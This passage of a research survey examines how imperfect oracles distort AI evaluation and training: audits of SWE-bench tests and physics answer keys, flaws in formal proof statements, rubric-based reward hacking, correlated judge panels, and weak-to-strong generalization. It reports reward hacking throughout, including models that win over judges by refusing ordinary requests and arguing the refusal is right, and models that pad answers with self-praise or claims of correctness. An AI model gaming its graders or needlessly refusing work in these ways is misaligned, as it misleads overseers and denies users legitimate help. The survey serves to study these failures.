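Gao and colleagues used a gold model that had learned from human comparisons, so it could repeat its labellers' mistakes. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same people's labels would probably reward the trick too, and the experiment would count it as a success. Dai and colleagues trained their gold model on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, so it imitates another model's preferences. They caution that models judge more consistently than people do.

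Blind spots that the proxy shares with the gold model make the proxy look safer than it is. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, a response that scored 4 on the proxy had an expected gold score of 3. Suppose a third of the gold score's variance is error, normally distributed around zero and independent of both true quality and the proxy's noise. The response's expected true quality is then 2, so the experimenter measures a shortfall of one point when the true shortfall is two.

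In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict scored well with the gold judge, partly by fooling it. The models' outputs also won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A falling gold score is therefore better evidence than a rising one, because a fall shows that the proxy and the gold model disagree, while a rise may mean that both are making the same mistake.

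### Test suites

Much of the recent auditing of test suites concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problems that developers have already fixed in open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch passes if it satisfies hidden tests taken from the project. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

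In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write stricter tests for those 500 tasks. Some ran code near the fix that the original tests didn't run. Others were written to catch plausible but wrong patches that the models had invented. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about 20%. In one task, the fix had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

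That 20% is the share of accepted patches that were wrong, which is not the false positive rate. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the stricter tests. If those tests are right and the original ones rejected no correct patches, 37.8% of the agent's patches were wrong and the original tests accepted 44% of those (16.6/37.8), which is the false positive rate. The runner-up lost only 12 points and went from trailing by 1.4 points to leading by 3.2, so weak tests can reverse a comparison between two models.

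Other audits give lower figures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from one agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 passing patches, of which 68 failed a broader set of the developers' own tests and 260 showed differences in behaviour. Reviewers examined a sample of 77 differences, drawn from suspicious patches. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct but couldn't settle the other 51, so between 29% and 95% of the sample could be wrong.

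Stricter tests can also be wrong. On MBPP, the set of short Python problems, the original tests accept 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that inspection showed only about half of those programs were wrong. They also cite an audit in which 61.9% of the repaired tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

Test suites reject correct programs when they require something the task description leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced a particular implementation. For example, one suite imported a function called "get_annotation", which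 the description never mentions, so valid solutions that lacked a function with that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't specify.

These percentages apply to tasks that a model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be common. They amount to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. Overly strict tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled the software's release notes, which named a parameter that the tests required.

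A test suite can measure ability poorly and still be good enough to train on. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on a leaky suite, which accepts some wrong programs, with training on a hardened version. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, and the same extra tests scored both. The hardened arm finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, which made it a misleading measure of ability.

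### Answer keys

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers examine apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. Of 308 cases, they traced 194 to a defective question or reference answer, 95 to the grader, and 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. One question didn't state which of two conventions to use, and the two gave energies that differed by a factor of four.

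The corrections also changed the differences between models, which an oracle comparison measures. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after correction.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6-Sol's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5 → 90.2 | 46.5 → 89.9 | −20.0 → +0.3 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3 → 78.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 | +6.3 → +13.8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0 → 87.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 | +10.5 → +9.2 |
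| CritPt | 32.3 → 87.5 | 17.7 → 54.6 | +14.6 → +32.9 |

On PHYBench, a 20-point difference between the models almost disappeared. On CritPt, the difference more than doubled.

The corrected scores are also biased. Ansari and colleagues dropped many flawed questions, leaving 116 of 202 in HLE-Physics, so the scores before and after correction cover different sets of questions. For PHYBench, HLE-Physics and two other benchmarks, they audited only questions on which every GPT-5.6-Sol attempt was marked wrong. This removes flawed questions that lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's score but keeps those that lowered only Gemini's, so it may exaggerate GPT-5.6-Sol's lead. It also misses questions where GPT-5.6-Sol's answer matched an incorrect answer key.

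But the choice of questions can't explain the whole change on CritPt. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers, so their experts derived new ones for 56 of the 70 questions. Before they repaired any question, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56. Even if it had failed the other 14, its overall score would have been 66%, about twice the reported 32.3%.

Other subjects have similar problems. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by the research organization FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, the source of HLE-Physics, were likely wrong. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common checking software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers in rewritten form.

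Experts can make mistakes even when solving problems they wrote themselves. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the experts re-examined those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. With a score this high, a few errors in the answer key could have accounted for most of the model's apparent mistakes.

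If Astra and an expert work independently, their agreement is strong evidence that both are right, because two separate mistakes would rarely produce the same long decimal number. They were not always independent, however. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, and because many problems adapt published calculations, an expert and a model could both copy an error from the same paper.

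### Proof checkers

When the oracle is a proof checker, most of the remaining risk is that someone mistranslated the problem into a formal statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some faults inflated scores by making a statement trivial, while others lowered scores by making it unprovable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues add that a model can exploit bugs in the surrounding software to make a proof appear to pass without proper verification by the kernel.

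The original problem may also be false. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests translation into Lean on 227 statements from university textbooks. Its release flags 18 that are false as written or lost necessary context during extraction. A faithful translation of a false statement has no proof, so a system can prove such an item only if the translation changed its meaning.

One way to look for these faults is to try to prove a theorem that should be out of reach. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a large Lean formalization written by AI agents. The formalization assumes some results from the literature, and if the formal versions of those results contradicted one another, Lean would accept a proof of anything. The mathematicians therefore had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to prove a stronger theorem than they thought reachable, or to refute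 one of the assumed results. They patched two problems, and found no more when they checked the main statements and spot-checked the assumed results by hand. Any remaining error would have to be in the assumed results or the definitions, and be subtle enough for the model to miss.

### Checking an oracle

As a model improves, oracle errors account for a larger share of its disagreements with the oracle. Suppose an oracle mislabels 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently of the model. The oracle is wrong in only 10% of its disagreements with a model that is right half the time, but in 84% of its disagreements with a model that is right 98% of the time. Experts who have time to review only a few items will therefore find the most oracle errors by checking those where a strong model disagrees with the oracle.

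Experts checking an oracle also need to sample the items where it agrees with people, because reviewing only the disagreements misses shared mistakes. Suppose people err on 20% of 1,000 questions, and the oracle gives the same wrong answers on half of those and is right on the rest. Experts who review the 100 disagreements will side with the oracle every time and conclude that it is flawless and that people err on 10% of questions. A random sample of 90 of the 900 agreements would contain about ten shared errors, which would correct both conclusions.

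Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about the error rate. Zhu and Kang checked 100 verdicts and found no errors, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. If they had found ten errors, the 95% interval would have run from about 5% to 18%.

A second oracle helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Two such oracles that each mislabel 10% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82%, and only 1.2% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong. The benefit is smaller when oracles share errors, as language models used as judges often do. Discarding the questions they disagree on also tends to remove hard ones, where people probably make the most mistakes, so human error measured on the remaining questions may be too low.

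When two reviews disagree, reporting both results shows the uncertainty better than an average would. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews. Researchers working with AI agents judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 34.1% broken. The engineers assessed each task before seeing the automated analysis. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so neither figure includes faults in the other 445.

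## Stronger judges as substitute oracles for open-ended tasks

Medical advice and creative writing have no answer key. Developers who train models on such tasks often use rubric rewards, which a language model computes by checking each response against a written list of criteria. To measure the harm from this training judge's mistakes, researchers score the same responses with a more capable model or a panel of several. The stronger judge serves the same purpose as the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it is only likely to be closer to the truth than the training judge, whereas the gold model was correct by definition.

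### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight. Most describe something a good response should contain, and a few describe something it should avoid. The judge decides whether each one applies, and the reward is

reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever. A rubric might give 5 points for telling the parent to get urgent medical care, 3 for listing signs of dehydration and 2 for explaining how to take the baby's temperature. A response that only tells the parent to get urgent care earns 5 of the 10 points, a score of 0.5, and so does one that covers the other two items but never mentions urgent care.

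A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric rewards the wrong things. Rescoring the same responses on the same rubric with a stronger judge can reveal only the first kind of error.

### Measuring exploitation with a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge in one pair of runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in another. Their reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

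Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge credited but had not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. Here is an invented example with four newly credited criteria.

| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel judges who accept it | Counts as exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
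| Names the likely diagnosis | 4 | 3 | no |
| Lists three warning signs | 3 | 0 | yes |
| Explains why antibiotics won't help | 2 | 0 | yes |
| Gives a date for a follow-up visit | 1 | 1 | no |

The rate is (3 + 2) / 10, or 50%. If two rejections were enough, the follow-up visit would count too and the rate would be 60%. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their figures as lower bounds, which is right as long as the panel's unanimous rejections are correct.

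| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 63% → 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together. The problem persisted in larger language models. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak judge started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, as it had with 7 billion.

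The level of the exploitation rate is hard to interpret, because random mistakes alone can make it high. The model writes a new response at each checkpoint, so a judge that errs at random will credit some unmet criteria that it rejected at the previous checkpoint. Suppose a model learns nothing and always meets the same 30 of 100 equally weighted criteria. If the judge gets each criterion wrong 10% of the time, it will newly credit about 6.3 unmet criteria and 2.7 met ones at each checkpoint. The exploitation rate is then 70%, even though the model hasn't exploited the judge. A rise in the rate is better evidence of exploitation, but it can also happen because the model has stopped making real improvements.

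Results on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, strengthen the case. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to apply the criteria. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

The two training judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the response met only part of a requirement. In 35%, the judge inferred something the response never stated, and in the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic. Better judges may therefore reduce these errors without changing which behaviours are rewarded in training.

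Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no panel. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses fell when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns to produce such responses without the rubric. Within each run, it tracked the panel's score with a correlation of at least 0.91. In the weak-judge runs, it stopped improving midway through training, near the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but the evidence for it depends on the panel's scores being right.

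### When the judge follows a faulty rubric

Accurate judging didn't ensure better answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models using the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

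The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Responses nearly tripled in length. The rubric-free comparison was also slanted, because the experimenters instructed the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That instruction is reasonable, but it partly accounts for the 78.4%.

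*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces the problem to the way rubrics add up points. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge the result on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

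| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Under a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the most important advice by adding easy items, as in the fever example. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. No trained model in the table returned to the untrained model's level, so the way points are added explains only part of the loss.

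The effect also varied by subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain the improvement in writing. Results in medicine are therefore a poor guide to how rubric training will affect a model's writing.

### Whether a falling score proves a decline

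*Rubric Dropout* used GPT-4o-mini to train Qwen3 models of three sizes. Every 20 steps, it scored their responses to separate test prompts with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a gold judge that costs about 20 times as much. The medical run described earlier, in which the gold score peaked at 31% and then fell, comes from this experiment. On science questions, the gold score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%. These results support those of Mahmoud and colleagues but aren't fully independent, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini and the same collection of rubrics.

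The paper argues that a biased gold judge can't explain the fall. If the gold score is true quality plus a bias, then

change in gold score = change in true quality + change in bias

A constant bias drops out, so a falling gold score would have to mean falling quality.

The weakness in this argument is that a judge with a fixed preference doesn't have a constant bias. The bias depends on how often responses trigger the preference, which changes during training. Suppose answers get much longer during training, and the share of criteria they meet rises from 50% to 55%. The gold judge wrongly credits 10% of unmet criteria throughout. It recognizes 90% of the met ones at first but only 75% at the end, because it misses points buried in long answers. Its score then falls from 50% to 46%, even though the answers have improved.

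*Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its test can't rule out errors of this kind, so it also examines the responses. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late response to the science questions hit the length limit. A real decline is therefore the most likely explanation, especially in science. The breakdown by criterion is weaker evidence. GPT-4o-mini credited many criteria that the gold judge rejected and hardly ever did the reverse, but a gold judge that missed buried points would produce the same pattern.

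As a remedy, it proposes dropping a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single criterion always counts toward the reward. Dropping about half raised the 8-billion-parameter model's late gold score by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The gold score still fell after its peak, by 16.4 points in science compared with 21.5 without dropout. Nearly all these settings had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

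### Planting a known bias

Researchers can study a changing bias directly if they put it there themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on a reward with two parts:

training reward = score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature

The features that earned a bonus were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The rule for the bonus never changed, but the average bonus grew as the model learned to use the feature. The experimenters recorded the bonus separately from the rest of the reward, so they knew how much of any rise in reward came from the planted bias.

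They tried each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. In six of the eight combinations, the model began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, it hadn't by the end of the run. Exploitation tended to start early when responses with the feature already scored well on the task, since ordinary learning then made the feature more common. An evaluation that ended at step 300 would have missed three of the six cases.

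Some of the exploited biases did serious harm. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark also scored by a model judge, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the model trained without the bonus, possibly because Arena-Hard's judge also gives higher scores for self-praise.

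Self-praise can raise a response's score even when no one has deliberately rewarded it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a rubric judge gave high scores to responses that merely claimed to be correct or to meet the criteria. At one late stage of training, all eight responses to a prompt got full marks in 41.2% of cases, so their scores could not be used to rank them. The paper regraded suspicious responses with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited.

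Researchers using the testbed know the planted bias for certain, but not the true quality. The ordinary judge, Qwen3.5-27B, has biases of its own, and Wang and colleagues treat its score only as a working reference.

### Comparing a judge with true labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K's school mathematics problems in two arms that differed only in the reward. In one arm, the reward came from the answer key. In the other, the model judged its own solutions by answering the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

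Averaged over six trials, accuracy in both arms rose from about 30% to over 90%, and the two stayed close together. An experimenter who stopped there would have measured almost no loss from imperfect feedback. But with much longer training, accuracy in the judge arm collapsed while its reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with statements that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

Showing the judge the correct answer on a small share of prompts largely prevented the collapse. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. One plausible explanation is that confident but wrong solutions receive little reward on those prompts, which discourages them on all prompts. It is not clear that 1% would be enough against other faults. Egashira and colleagues, who worked with deliberately faulty checkers, had to use a perfect checker at every second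 step to prevent collapse.

A judge can also catch faulty reasoning that an answer key misses. In another experiment, models saw the correct answer alongside each problem in training and a random answer at test time. Models trained on the key, or on whether the answer was correct, learned to justify whatever answer they were given. A model trained on whether the reasoning led logically from the question to an answer ignored the misleading hint often enough to solve over 80% of the test problems.

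The paper then tested whether a model's answers stay faithful to a passage. It trained one model on answer keys for reading-comprehension questions, and another on the same keys plus a judge's verdict on whether the passage supported the answer. Adding the judge raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on passages that contradict common knowledge, but lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0% on ordinary passages. Both tests had answer keys and no model was trained on the judge's verdicts alone, so the experiment shows that a judge can usefully supplement true labels in some cases, but not that it can replace them.

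### Errors that strong judges share

GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, has also served as a gold judge, and models learned to fool it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller Qwen3 judges on GPT-OSS-120B's scores for general prompts, then trained language models against those judges. Gupta and Joshi describe this experiment in their survey.

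When the training judge gave a score without reasoning, the gold score eventually fell, whatever the judge's size. When the judge had also learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, the gold score kept rising. The researchers read more than 100 responses from one of the high-scoring models and found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that persuaded the judge that the refusal was right. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it, and the trick also fooled GPT-4.1.

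Neither the gold judge's score nor the training judges' accuracy indicated this. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without showing them GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, these judges agreed with the gold judge almost as well as those trained to imitate its reasoning (85.1 against 85.9 on a 100-point scale), but models trained against the non-imitating judges ended with falling gold scores. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning probably gave the training judge the same weaknesses, so a model that learned to exploit one could exploit both.

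The trick took a long time to appear, with the gold score rising quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs ended before step 500. The settings differ, but the steady exploitation rate they found with GPT-OSS-120B might not stay steady under longer training.

Adding judges to a panel helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

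effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which makes the panel worth only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5. Errors were less correlated between judges from different models than between judges that differed only in their training seed, but changing the model family didn't remove the correlation. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7 judges, so three rejections from it are much weaker evidence than three independent rejections.

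Strong judges can also contradict each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two of them, without a rubric, to compare science answers from before and after training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. An experimenter who used only one of these judges would have reported a clear result, but its direction would have depended on the choice of judge.

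### Whether experts agree with the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with human experts on 100 medical and 100 science prompts, with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each subject. They used macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to identifying passes and fails.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
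| GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel members' scores are within the range that other studies report for agreement between human graders. The check also confirms that GPT-4o-mini is the worst of these judges, though only by about 3 to 7 points. But it gives no reason to trust the panel over GPT-OSS-120B, which matched the experts just as well. When the panel rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credited, the experts might agree with either. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation measured with the strong judge could therefore be due to errors by the panel.

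The experts also graded responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but none from the models trained against a judge. Nobody has tested whether the panel still agrees with experts on the long, list-filled answers that appear late in training, where a changing bias would do the most damage. Such a test wouldn't need many labels. With 300 expert labels each for responses from the first and last checkpoints, a fall in agreement from 80% to 70% would be about three times its standard error.

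## Whether findings from checkable tasks carry over to tasks no one can check

An oracle comparison would be most useful on tasks where even experts can't reliably tell good work from bad, but nobody can run one on those tasks. Researchers instead choose a task with known answers, withhold the answers during training, and then use them to see how well the training worked.

A model trained on imperfect labels turns out the same whether or not someone has a hidden answer key, so in this respect a checkable task with its answers hidden is a good stand-in for a task no one can check. If a finding fails to carry over, the cause must be some other difference between the tasks, such as the mistakes judges make or how much the model already knows.

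### Weak models in place of people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model to play the part of a human supervisor and a large one to play a model that knows more than people do. They trained the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on true labels, as a ceiling. The main result is the performance gap recovered:

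performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the experiment with GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-2 was right 64.7% of the time, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%, so

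performance gap recovered = (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7) = 13.2 / 28.7 = 46%

The cost of feedback was 93.4 − 77.9 = 15.5 points. The table adds two datasets of questions about short passages.

| | SciQ | CosmosQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 64.7 | 67.2 | 64.9 |
| Student | 77.9 | 72.0 | 65.9 |
| Ceiling | 93.4 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| Gap recovered | 46% | 21% | 4% |
| Gap recovered with confidence loss | 61% | 27% | −11% |

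GPT-2 was about equally accurate on all three datasets, but its labels were far more useful on SciQ than on BoolQ. Someone who applied the 46% from SciQ to BoolQ would have predicted a student accuracy of 76%, about ten points too high.

The last row uses a method from Burns and colleagues that adds a term to the training loss to encourage the student to keep its own answers when they contradict the supervisor's. The method improved results on two datasets and worsened them on BoolQ. With a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, it helped on BoolQ too, raising the share of the gap recovered from 18% to 33%.

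Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On the language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

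Students did much worse on reward modelling, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging because reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to the open-ended work that people find hard to judge. Burns and colleagues raised recovery to 30–40% by first training the student on the text of the responses and then stopping at the best moment, but they needed true labels to identify that moment.

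They leave the cause of the difference open. One possible cause is that the "true" labels in reward modelling are people's preferences. Random errors in the test labels can't explain the difference, because they shrink the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor, 1 − 2p, where p is the error rate. But if annotators share habits too subtle for the weak supervisor to pick up, the ceiling model can learn those habits from their labels and score higher as a result. Part of the missing 90% might then have little to do with response quality.

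The experiments also showed something like overoptimization. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of those mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues didn't use any of their reward models to train a language model, so the 10% figure leaves out any further loss that such training would cause.

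### When the test data differ from the training data

These supervisors labelled the same kind of data they had learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones for a stronger student. On 11 of 19 types of corruption, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. Weak labels can therefore do harm when the data is unfamiliar to the supervisor, even if they help on familiar data.

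Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, separated the loss caused by weak labels from the loss caused by moving to new data. They used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. In each run, a supervisor with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned from one dataset's true labels, then labelled more of that dataset to train a student with 8 billion parameters. They tested the student on the other two datasets in the same category.

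Their calculation uses two ceilings, one trained on true labels from the new dataset and one trained on true labels from the original dataset. With every model scored on the new dataset,

total loss = (new-data ceiling − original-data ceiling) + (original-data ceiling − student)

The first bracket is the loss from transfer, since neither ceiling learned from weak labels. The second is the loss from weak supervision, since both models learned from the original dataset. For example, a Llama student trained on weak labels from the HelpSteer3 dataset agreed with 54.42% of the preferences in another dataset, Anthropic Helpful. The two ceilings scored 72.64% and 60.98%, so

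18.22 points = 11.66 from transfer + 6.56 from weak supervision

The table gives the averages over all 24 combinations.

| Training method | Loss from transfer | Loss from weak supervision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | 5.22 | 1.15 | 6.37 |
| Confidence loss | 5.22 | 1.05 | 6.27 |
| SEAM, in which the student writes reasons for the supervisor to choose between | 5.22 | 2.83 | 8.05 |
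| ANCHOR, which limits changes to the student's internal representations | 5.22 | 0.23 | 5.45 |

With plain training, perfect labels on the original kind of prompt would have removed only 18% of the loss on new data.

The supervisors were hardly weak, trailing the ceiling by only 0.3 to 5.3 points on the helpfulness datasets, so the results don't show that weak supervision generally does little harm. Some of the transfer loss may also reflect legitimate disagreement about what makes an answer helpful, since people labelled HelpSteer3 and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. The datasets also differ in their prompts and typical response lengths, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the loss.

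These small gaps also make the "performance gap recovered" metric unreliable. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen supervisor scored 71.05% and the ceiling was 71.31%. A student that scored 71.50% therefore recovered 173% of the gap, and one that scored 73.80% recovered over 1,000%. The standard deviation between training runs was about 0.7 points, more than twice the gap. In such cases, the plain difference in points is more informative.

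### Which mistakes a student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical reason why equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. They measure error as an average square and study students that can represent only certain patterns. In the simplest case, the student learns the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest:

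student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Figures like these could arise if the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels, and the supervisors' error consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the larger part.

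The same reasoning suggests that human mistakes will do the most damage when a student can predict them from the responses. If evaluators favour long responses, the student can easily learn to favour them too. If evaluators make mistakes because they occasionally lose concentration, the responses don't show when this happened, so the student has little to copy.

No amount of unlabelled data can show whether a student trained on a supervisor's labels will have a lower error than the supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs and the supervisors' labels are identical but the true labels differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 3 lower than that supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. Without the true labels, a developer would see the same data in both situations and have to make the same decision.

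A developer with several supervisors can use a few clean labels to decide how much weight to give each. The number of labels needed depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on how complex the student is. The proofs cover students that respond linearly to their labels, such as a simple classifier on top of a frozen network. Fine-tuning a whole language model doesn't meet this condition, so for language models the result is a warning about what can happen and can't be used to predict the loss.

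### Non-experts supervise and experts grade

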